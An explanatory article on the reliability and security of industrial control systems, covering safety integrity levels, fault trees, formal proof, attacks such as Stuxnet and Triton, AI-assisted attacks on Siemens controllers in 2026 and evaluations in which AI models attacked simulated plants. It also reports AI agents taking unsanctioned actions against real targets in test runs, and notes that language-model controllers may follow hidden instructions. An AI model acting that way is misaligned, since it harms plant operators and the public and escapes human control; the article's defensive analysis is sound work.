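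| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 44 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 53 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 459 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 525 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 5,250 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 52,500 |

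Engineers calculate hardware failure rates and compare them with these limits. For software, the standard mostly lists methods that developers should use, with stricter ones at higher levels. An annex also explains how to estimate software failure rates from experience, but the article *Against Software Reliability?* reports that few engineers have used it.

So a SIL 4 label on a program mainly describes how carefully people wrote it. Nobody has shown that these methods produce the failure rates in the table. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Ladkin (2005) advised engineers to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate.

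Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warned against giving up on measurement, because it is possible in at least some cases and a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Judging by the table, measurement may be feasible for protection systems, which act so rarely that engineers can simulate centuries' worth of emergencies. At one minute per simulated emergency, the 46,050 demands for SIL 4 take about 32 days. But the simulations must resemble real emergencies, and someone has to know the right response to each.

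### Fault trees and STPA

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The water tank overflows if the gauge reads too low and the cut-off also fails. If the gauge goes wrong once in ten years and the cut-off fails on 4.4% of demands, the tree gives

$$0.1 \times 0.044 = 0.0044$$

overflows a year, or one in about 230 years.

A fault tree gives an accurate result only if its list of failures is complete. A tree that listed only broken parts would have missed the problem at Taum Sauk, where the probes were not broken but had been raised so high that the cut-off was certain to act too late. The true rate for a tank with the same problem would be one overflow in ten years.

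STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), Leveson's method of hazard analysis, focuses on control actions. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the states that could lead to them, and draw the control loops. They then check each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. For the tank, the control action is running the pump.

| How the action could be unsafe | Running the pump |
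|---|---|
| It does not happen when needed | The tank runs dry and households have no water |
| It happens when it should not | The pump starts when the tank is already full |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pump starts before staff have put the gauge back after repairs |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The pump keeps running after the tank is full |

Finally, the analysts look for reasons each unsafe action might happen. The pump might run too long because the gauge has moved, because the set point dates from before the wall sank, because the cut-off works only when both probes are wet, or because staff raised the probes to avoid unnecessary stops. None of these involves a broken part, and each suggests a requirement, such as stopping the pump when either probe is wet, or remeasuring the heights of the probes and the wall after any change.

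These reasons are easy to list after the Taum Sauk accident, but a team working in 2003 might have missed some of them, because STPA prompts people to ask questions without guaranteeing that they think of the answers. It also gives no probabilities. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues used a car's collision avoidance system to compare STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that examines a system part by part. In their 2019 paper, the two methods found mostly the same hazards, and each found a few that the other missed. This is only one case study, but it suggests using both kinds of method.

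### Simpler designs and independent cut-offs

The cheapest improvement to the tank is an overflow pipe, which drains excess water safely even if the gauge or the program is wrong. Taum Sauk's owner added a spillway when it rebuilt the reservoir. Dulac and colleagues argue that removing a hazard in this way is usually cheaper and more effective than adding protection systems. This is not always possible, since an airliner has no equivalent of a spillway, and simpler designs often do less or cost more to run.

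A separate cut-off is the next best choice, and the Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, shows its value. Its designers relied on software for safety checks that hardware had done in the earlier Therac-20. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Investigators later found one of the same programming errors in the Therac-20, where it had blown fuses but harmed nobody.

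Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards is normally unjustified, because they may fail together. In 2012 Littlewood and John Rushby found a way around this when one of the two is very simple. Let the complex system fail on a fraction $p_A$ of demands, and let $p_B$ be the chance that the simple one contains any design fault at all. Whether the simple one has a fault is a fixed fact that does not vary from one emergency to the next. If it has none, it always works. If it has one, assume the worst, that it fails every time the complex system does. Then

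$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

If the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands and engineers are 99% sure that the simple one has no design faults, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most one in a million. This holds only if the evidence for the two numbers does not share the same mistakes. The calculation also covers only design faults, so it would not account for the switch at Buncefield, which had a simple job but failed because a padlock was missing.

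### Formal proof

A formal proof can show mathematically that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, whereas testing checks only a sample of the program's behavior. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote the proof.

Such proofs work well for what they cover. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which turn source code into machine code, and found more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found a few bugs in the parts outside the proof, but after about six years of computer time they had found none in the verified parts. The driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998, use about 86,000 lines of safety software that engineers developed with proofs.

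Such examples are rare because verification is expensive. CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The proof of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. Autexier notes that developers have used these methods only where a standard requires them, as at the higher SILs, or where a failure would be extremely expensive. In May 2026, Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* still described verified code as too expensive for most production software.

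AI has changed this quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The company's model Claude wrote the proofs in collaboration with Theorem, a verification company. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

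The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements, and for each one Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, or roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction in a typical program, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

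If a proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. The same method can also be used on older software written in many languages. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a similar proof for a complete program on x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers.

The libraries are general software, not industrial controllers, and a program that never crashes can still run a pump for too long. The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves normally and each program runs as a single thread. OpenNET lists faults from multithreading and abnormal hardware among the remaining risks. Multithreading faults include bugs like the one that silenced the alarms in Ohio in 2003, and hardware faults include the flipped bit that Airbus suspects in the A320.

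### Proving the wrong thing

Proofs have become easier to write, but someone still has to decide what to prove, and a proof checker cannot help with that. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that "a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result".

In one example, an AI system had to formalize the false step that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). Its version required $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In a separate study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements passed the computer's basic checks, but only 60.5% expressed the original meaning.

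People can review the statements, which are far shorter than the proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends that developers name the property they proved and everything they took on trust, instead of calling software "formally verified". Testing can also help. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it followed a written definition of Python. The proof alone could not show that this definition matched real Python. The researchers also compared the interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

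The value of a proof about flight controls depends on whether anyone states the right property to prove. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible timing of a false signal. If Airbus's engineers had tried to prove that no sequence of spikes from a single sensor unit could push the A330's nose down sharply, the failed attempt would have led them to the 1.2-second gap. That property would have been a natural one to state, because they wanted the aircraft to have it.

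MCAS is a harder case. Boeing could have proved that the software met its specification. To prove that one false signal could never move the stabilizer further than a pilot could counter, Boeing would have had to assume how quickly pilots react, and it would probably have used four seconds.

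## Deliberate attacks and AI systems acting on industrial controls

Failure rates and proofs describe how a system behaves when nobody is trying to break it. An attacker can choose when to strike, and can disable a control system and its protection together instead of waiting for both to fail by chance.

### Why simple controllers are easy to misuse

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and runs pumps, valves and motors. Engineers designed many PLCs and their message formats when anyone who could send a command was probably in the same building. Modbus, a 1979 format that is still widely used, originally had no way to check who had sent a message. A controller without such a check carries out any correctly formatted command. Leaving out the check was reasonable until owners connected their plants to outside networks.

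PLCs also stay in service for decades. Updating one may require stopping the process, and a bad update can cause an accident, so owners delay updates.

In the water tank example, an attacker who can change the controller's settings only has to raise the set point above the rim to keep the pump running. A cut-off switch with its own wiring would still stop the pump unless the switch had a latent fault, which it would about 4.4% of the time with yearly tests. With one such attack a year, the tank would overflow about once in 23 years. But if the cut-off is a program on the same network, the attacker can disable it too, and the tank overflows every year. In the beta-factor model, an attack through a shared network has a $\beta$ close to 100%.

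In January 2024 hackers made a real water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas. It overflowed for at least half an hour, doing little harm, until the city disconnected the controls and ran the tank by hand.

### What earlier attacks achieved

Stuxnet, a program that researchers discovered in 2010, broke centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The United States and Israel are widely thought to have written it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months and kept enriching uranium. Stuxnet also infected about 100,000 computers elsewhere but did no known physical damage there, because it acted only on equipment arranged like that at Natanz. Its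 creators must have known the plant in detail.

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian power companies remotely opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The attackers had also wrecked some of the remote-control equipment, but staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

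A year later, a program did the switching itself at one substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had apparently also tried to disable protective relays, so that equipment would be at risk when staff restored the power, but had failed because of mistakes in their program.

The 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant is the most worrying of these cases because the intruders got into the safety controllers, which shut the plant down in an emergency. Disabling them would have done no harm by itself, but the next fault, accidental or deliberate, could then have caused an explosion or a gas release. The controllers detected an inconsistency between their processors and shut down the plant, as a fail-safe design should, and the shutdown exposed the attack. A physical key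 on the controllers could have blocked changes to their program, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. Like the padlock at Buncefield, the key was a simple safeguard that wasn't needed for daily operation.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, which run machinery in factories, power plants and waterworks. The agencies say the attackers look for controllers that are exposed to the internet and have outdated software or weak access controls. The scripts are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and can read and change data in a controller. The targeted models include safety controllers. The agencies think the attackers are probably studying the plants and preparing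 to disrupt them later.

The advisory therefore describes attempts and some intrusions, but no physical damage. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Iranian hackers had targeted water systems in several US states that month, but the agencies refer only to "threat actors".

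The agencies say AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time that such attacks require, but they give no measurements. Siemens told Smart Industry, in *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, that the advisory described no new vulnerabilities, only controllers that owners may have set up or operated insecurely. Both claims can be right, because AI makes old weaknesses easier to exploit. The main remedies are still to disconnect controllers from the internet, install updates and restrict who can change the program.

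The FBI's warning of 5 December is broader and less specific. It describes campaigns since at least October against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement" (quoted in Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI calls the technology "super intelligence" because an executive order prescribes that term for AI, and does not mean superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous incidents". According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), CISA gave no count and did not separate attempts from break-ins. It also said that the tools make attacks faster and more numerous without changing the techniques, and in the campaigns documented so far people still chose the targets.

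Attempted attacks can far outnumber successful intrusions. In one of these campaigns, the security company CrowdStrike found that a group based in China had targeted more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries, and had planted malicious software at nine of them. Planting software in a ministry's network does not by itself give an intruder control of industrial equipment, and neither the FBI nor CISA reported any physical damage. However, companies do not always disclose such incidents, and an intruder preparing for a later attack has good reason to leave the machinery alone.

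The tools are hard to withdraw. ARTEX, the free program that both agencies named, disappeared from its main download site on 8 October after reports of abuse. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages up to late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the pages belong to researchers.

### Tests in simulated plants

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated networks, including Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack in April 2026, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that within weeks a newer version had completed the attack.

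Two companies published tests in October. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory with real equipment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test by the security company Frenos, which asked ten models to plan attacks but not carry them out.

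| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, April | Attack a simulated industrial control system | Not completed |
| AISI, May | The same | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Booz Allen, October | Reach and move industrial equipment | Every objective met in eight scenarios |
| Frenos, October | Write a complete attack plan | Three models succeeded about 90% of the time |

Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from zero in April matters more. In the Booz Allen test, the models needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the industrial controls. Both companies sell security services, so they gain from alarming results. Frenos also gave the models information about their targets that a real attacker would have to collect. But it used fairly basic software to guide them and thought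 better software would have improved their scores.

A later test partly answers the objection that the early results came from weakly defended networks. AISI's simulated networks in April were small and poorly protected, with nobody defending them, according to *That Mythos moment*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a route for them to find. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse for the test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Zero Energy, despite its name, simulates an ordinary company network, so the test is evidence about breaking into a firm's network, not about operating its plant.

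Safeguards on commercial models will not keep these abilities from attackers for long. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also holds for industrial systems, open-weight models should match the May result by about now.

Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* argues that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker can look for one weakness across thousands of systems while defenders must fix those systems one by one. The argument is stronger for industrial plants than for offices, since a plant may have to wait for its next planned shutdown to install an update. Even a failed attack can harm a plant. Excess network traffic alone stopped two pumps at the Browns Ferry reactor in 2006, and an AI agent could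 produce heavy traffic just by exploring a plant's network.

### AI that operators use themselves

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes the risk that attackers will use AI against infrastructure from the risk that the AI that operators install in it will fail.

Most of this AI seems to give advice. Utilities use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*). Wilden quotes an expert who said most utilities would be unable to trace the information behind an AI system's actions or explain them afterwards, which limits wider use. The US Department of Energy is funding tools that would support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

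Advice can still have physical effects. If a forecast puts demand on a grid at 25,000 MW and actual demand is 4% higher, operators have to find another 1,000 MW at short notice. They normally hold reserves for this, but if forecasts at several companies were wrong in the same way, all of them could use up their reserves.

AI systems already control some industrial equipment. Since 2018, Google has let an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centers. Every five minutes the system picks new settings, which a local control system checks against fixed limits before applying them. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a machine-learning controller run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. These projects are promising, but they involve narrow tasks and keep conventional controls in place.

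The main official advice is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, issued in December 2025 by CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries. It warns that models can become less accurate as a plant changes and that AI can bypass safety processes. It asks operators to understand what AI adds to their risks, use it only where there is a good case for it, test it continually and keep people responsible for safety. It strongly advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It also favors sending data out of a plant for analysis over giving an outside AI system permanent access. This recommendation is probably the most useful, because it limits the damage if the AI makes a mistake or somebody takes control of it.

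In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that companies are adopting AI in critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. They expect people to have fewer chances to step in as AI replaces staff. They recommend that governments and companies act now, while changing course is still affordable, by applying established methods for making technology resilient.

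The comparison with the internet is good, since the exposed Siemens controllers are a late result of those connections. Pendleton and colleagues' statement that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid goes further than Wilden's account of maintenance lists and forecasts. But New York's regulators have also audited how utilities use AI and warned of a "growing dependency", according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI needs electricity, water and communications. A blackout could therefore cut off the AI that an operator relies on to restart the grid.

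### Fixed rules and learned controllers

A fixed rule for the tank's pump is one line long: run the pump when the reading is below the set point. A learned controller is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of numbers, which a computer adjusts until the function performs well on recorded or simulated data.

A fixed rule is easier to predict than a learned controller, because an engineer can work out from the program how it will respond to any reading, including a false one. A learned controller's output may change sharply after a small change in its inputs, and nobody can predict when by reading its learned parameters. Controllers built on language models are even harder to predict, because they may respond differently to the same input or follow instructions that someone has hidden in a document.

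Learned controllers have an advantage when the evidence is spread over many sensors. At Taum Sauk, the flow through the pumps gave a second estimate of the water level:

$$\hat h(t) = h_0 + \frac{1}{A}\int_0^t (q_{in} - q_{out})\,dt$$

A controller trained on years of data might have learned this relationship and reacted when the gauge's readings stopped matching it. A fixed rule could make the same comparison if someone thought to write it. But if engineers had retrained the controller each month while the gauge was slipping, it might have learned to treat the wrong readings as normal.

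Training a controller does not solve the problem of missing requirements. A learned version of MCAS might have ignored a broken vane, but only if Boeing had included broken vanes in the training simulations, and the simulations Boeing ran left out most of the effects of a broken vane. Nobody knows in advance what a learned controller will do in a situation missing from its training data, whereas people can work out beforehand how a fixed rule will fail.

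Learned controllers differ most from simple ones in how hard they are to check. The Taum Sauk cut-off had two probes, each wet or dry, so it had four possible inputs. A learned controller that reads 20 sensors, each with 100 possible values, has $10^{40}$ possible inputs. Mathematical proof can help. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, made of 45 small neural networks, and found a case in which one network violated a property. Some of the proofs took days, even though each network had only 300 artificial neurons. Large language models are much larger, with billions of parameters.

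A plant can get much of the benefit of a learned controller while limiting it with a fixed rule, as Google does. The learned controller could run the pump, for example, while a simple cut-off with its own sensor stops the pump when the level nears the rim. The AI must not be able to change the cut-off, because it could then cause both the controller and the cut-off to fail, as could an attacker who can reach both through the network.

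### Can capable AI cause harm through weak controls?

A controller that carries out any well-formed command will run a pump the same way whether the command came from an engineer, a criminal or an AI system. Weak controls could therefore also let capable AI cause physical harm, either because people misuse it or because it pursues something its developers did not intend. The second possibility is no longer purely theoretical. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a test in which AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. None of the reported targets was an industrial plant.

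Such harm fits only part of the definition of superstupidity. The controller does what its designers specified in a situation where that is wrong, as MCAS did, but somebody or something has created the situation on purpose. (How much this should count in setting priorities is a separate question.)

Manual override is the first obstacle. It works if people can notice the problem and act before the harm is done. For the tank, the time available is

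$$t = \frac{A\,(H-h)}{q_{in}-q_{out}}$$

A tank with a cross-section of 100 square meters, water 1.5 meters below the rim and a net inflow of 50 liters a second takes 50 minutes to overflow, which is enough time for someone to drive to the site. In Spain in 2025, the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large trip. Manual control therefore protects slow processes and helps with recovery, as it did in Ukraine, but it cannot stop a fast failure. It helps less if the attacker has falsified the readings, as at Natanz.

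Physical interlocks are a stronger obstacle. Even an attacker who fully controls the software cannot close a spring-loaded relief valve or block an overflow pipe. But many plants have replaced hardwired protection with programmable safety controllers, and attackers have targeted these controllers in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Interlocks also protect only against the hazards their designers considered. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands.

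Differences between plants limit how far an attack can spread. Stuxnet's developers had to study one plant closely, and their work was useless against others. AI seems most likely to weaken this protection, because much of the work of an attack is studying each plant, and the models in Booz Allen's laboratory found their way around unfamiliar equipment in minutes. But a laboratory is much tidier than a forty-year-old refinery, where the drawings may be out of date and the staff may not know what every valve does.

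Suppose that AI makes it affordable to attack 100 plants, and that each attack has an independent 5% chance of causing serious damage. The attackers should expect to seriously damage about five plants. The chance of seriously damaging at least one is over 99%, but the chance of seriously damaging 20 or more is less than one in a million. The chances are not independent if the plants use controllers with the same flaw or rely on the same AI service. Owners who buy the same equipment as everyone else and connect it in the same way lose much of the protection that variety provides.

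## How much harm these failures have done and could do

Most of the evidence about harm comes from accidents, because attacks on industrial controls have done little physical damage so far. The costs below are rough and not adjusted for inflation.

| Accident | Deaths | Other people affected | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taum Sauk, 2005 | 0 | 5 injured | 25 minutes | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
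| Buncefield, 2005 | 0 | Over 40 injured | 5 days | About £1 billion |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | Passengers of grounded fleets | 20-month grounding | Over $20 billion |
| North American blackout, 2003 | About 90 in New York City | 50 million | Up to 4 days | $4 to $10 billion |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 8 reported | Over 55 million | Up to 16 hours | About €1.6 billion |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | At least 16 injured | 87 days | Over $60 billion |
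| Fukushima, 2011 | Over 2,000, mostly linked to the evacuation | About 160,000 evacuated | Years | Nearly $200 billion |

Automatic equipment played the smallest part in the two most expensive accidents. Most of the harm at Fukushima would have happened even with perfect valve logic. The 737 MAX is the worst case that clearly fits the strict definition of superstupidity.

Deaths from blackouts are easy to miss. News reports linked about eleven deaths to the 2003 blackout. In 2012 Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared New York City's death records with the usual numbers for the season and found about 90 extra deaths over two days, mostly from disease. The figure for Spain and Portugal includes only deaths that somebody linked to the blackout at the time, so it is probably too low.

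### Counting deaths that involved computers

In 1994 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie published a count of about 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths worldwide by the end of 1992. His 1996 book *Knowing Machines* reprints the count.

MacKenzie read every issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann had collected reports of computer failures since 1976. He looked for an official inquiry into each fatal case. He counted any programmable electronic device as a computer, and he included an accident if a computer was an important cause, even if the computer had not broken.

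| Main cause | Deaths | Largest case |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fault or interference | 48 | 22 in US military helicopters |
| Software error | 30 | 28 in a missile attack on Dhahran |
| Interaction between people and computers | 988 plus "tens" | 290 on an Iranian airliner |
| Too little information | 9 | 2 in cars that accelerated suddenly |

The "tens" were cancer patients at a hospital in North Staffordshire, England. For nine years, staff there corrected radiation doses by hand without realizing that the software already made the same correction, so about 1,000 patients received too little radiation.

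The attack on Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, took place in 1991. An American Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile because of a rounding error in its clock. The software counted time in tenths of a second, but a tenth has no exact binary form, so each conversion to seconds came out about 0.0001% too low. An upgrade had made the conversion more accurate but missed one place in the program, which therefore compared two slightly different times. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, so the difference was about

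$$100 \times 3600 \times 0.000001 = 0.36 \text{ seconds}$$

A Scud travels about 600 meters in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. Restarting the system would have removed the error in about a minute. The army knew about the problem but assumed nobody would run a battery for that long. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

MacKenzie put the total number of deaths at 1,100 ± 1,000. A stricter definition could remove most of the cases, while industrial accidents missing from the count might at most double it. Four events account for 903 of the deaths: the loss of an airliner in Antarctica in 1979, the shooting down of a Korean airliner, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner, and the crash near Strasbourg. The Iranian airliner is a doubtful case of computer failure, because the American warship's computer correctly tracked it as climbing while the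 crew believed it was descending toward them. But the ship's large display could not show changes in altitude as they happened, so the design may have contributed.

Software errors leave no wreckage, and MacKenzie suspected they were underreported. Even so, the cases closest to the strict definition are a small part of the total. Deaths from software errors, physical faults, robots and other automated machinery add up to about 110, including several disputed cases.

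A later count gives a much larger number. In *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* (2014), Ko, Dosono and Duriseti searched English-language news from 1980 to 2012 for the word "glitch" and grouped 386,381 articles into 58,577 stories. They read the articles in 6,705 of these stories and found that 3,977 of the stories were about software problems. Forty-seven stories reported at least 1,691 deaths in total. Scaling this up to all the software stories, they estimated 15,000 deaths.

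That estimate is probably too high. Ko and colleagues read every story with six or more articles, and a crash that kills 100 people nearly always gets that many, so the unread stories should contain far fewer deaths on average. They also relied on journalists to identify the cause. On the other hand, they missed accidents that no English-language newspaper called a glitch.

Even 15,000 deaths over 32 years is fewer than 500 a year, compared with more than a million a year on the world's roads. But neither count gives a risk per hour of use. As MacKenzie pointed out, that would require knowing how long people had spent near the machines.

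### Lives saved by automation

Airbus divides jet airliners into four generations. Its accident statistics show roughly these lifetime averages:

| Generation | Typical technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dials and early autopilots | 3 |
| 2 | Better autopilots and automatic thrust | Under 1 |
| 3 | Electronic displays and flight management computers | 0.2 |
| 4 | Fly-by-wire with protection against stalls | 0.1 |

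(Airbus puts the 737 MAX in the third generation, because it does not have full fly-by-wire controls.)

Automation did not cause all of the improvement. The first generation flew mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, with less reliable engines, poorer weather forecasts and less radar coverage. Training has also improved, and the newest aircraft often belong to the richest airlines. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because both have flown during the same decades.

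Suppose that there are 35 million flights a year, that a fatal accident kills 60 people on average, and that automation deserves half the credit for the last improvement. It then saves

$$0.5 \times 35 \times (0.2 - 0.1) \times 60 \approx 105$$

lives a year, and would make up for the two MAX crashes in a little over three years. This leaves out all the earlier improvements. It also leaves out ground-proximity warnings, which greatly reduced crashes into mountains. The A320 that crashed near Strasbourg had no such warning, partly because the airline thought it gave too many false alarms.

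The evidence from cars is better because researchers could compare otherwise similar cars with and without electronic stability control. This system compares a car's actual turning with the driver's steering and brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. The US road safety agency estimated that it saved nearly 2,000 lives in the United States in 2015, more than MacKenzie's worldwide total for all computer-related deaths up to 1992. Simple automatic controls have therefore almost certainly saved far more lives than they have taken. That does not excuse a bad controller, since Boeing could have kept the benefits of automation and still compared the readings from two vanes.

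### The US ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 a network failure stopped flights from taking off across the United States. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and affected 17 of the 22 centers that control aircraft between airports. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (PBS News, 2026) reports that it was the second nationwide stop since the September 2001 attacks, after one in January 2023.

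FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that the preliminary root cause of the nationwide ground stop was the "bad installation" of a router, a device that directs network traffic. He said a fault in the main fiber-optic line kept the router from configuring itself properly, and the router then flooded the network (ABC News, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, 2026). The FAA had earlier described about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which its old equipment could not handle. The agency found no sign of a cyberattack.

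L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said a recent change from copper to fiber had made it worse. The router's manufacturer, however, said the device had worked as the installer configured it. Both statements could be true, since a device can follow its settings and still be incompatible with other devices on the network. The failure resembles the one at Browns Ferry in 2006, where too much network traffic stopped two pump controllers.

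Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day. Major airlines cancelled 9,082 of them, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), and the FAA said that some of the cancellations had other causes. At 100 passengers per flight, the major airlines' cancellations would have affected about 900,000 people.

The stop was costly, but it put the system in a safe state. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says the agency acted "out of an abundance of caution". An aircraft that has not taken off can wait for hours, whereas MCAS acted on aircraft in flight, which could not stop. The routers carried information and moved no machinery, so the failure fits only the loose definition of superstupidity. The stop could also have been shorter. L3Harris needed several hours to find the source of the failure, according to CBS News' *During nationwide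 ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026).

### What could make a failure global

The ground stop affected one country because each country runs its own air traffic network. But a failure can cross borders if many countries use the same product. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

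The harm was still limited, because few of those computers controlled machinery and nearly all worked again within days. To do much more harm, a failure would have to damage equipment that takes months to replace, or disable something that people cannot manage without for a few days. It would also have to hit many places at once, so that none could help the others.

A solar storm could trigger this kind of failure in power grids. In March 1989, a storm distorted the current on Quebec's long power lines. Protective relays responded by disconnecting seven devices that kept the voltage stable, all within about a minute. The grid collapsed, and six million people lost power for about nine hours. The relays had followed settings that did not account for solar storms. A larger storm could affect grids on several continents, though not equally, because the currents it induces depend on latitude,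 local rock and the length of the lines.

### A blackout lasting months

A blackout would last months only if many large transformers burned out. Replacements can take years to arrive. A control fault could cause this if it kept relays at many substations from tripping during a severe disturbance. Utilities use relays of different ages from several manufacturers, and they share some spare transformers, so an accidental blackout of this length is unlikely, but an attacker could try to cause one.

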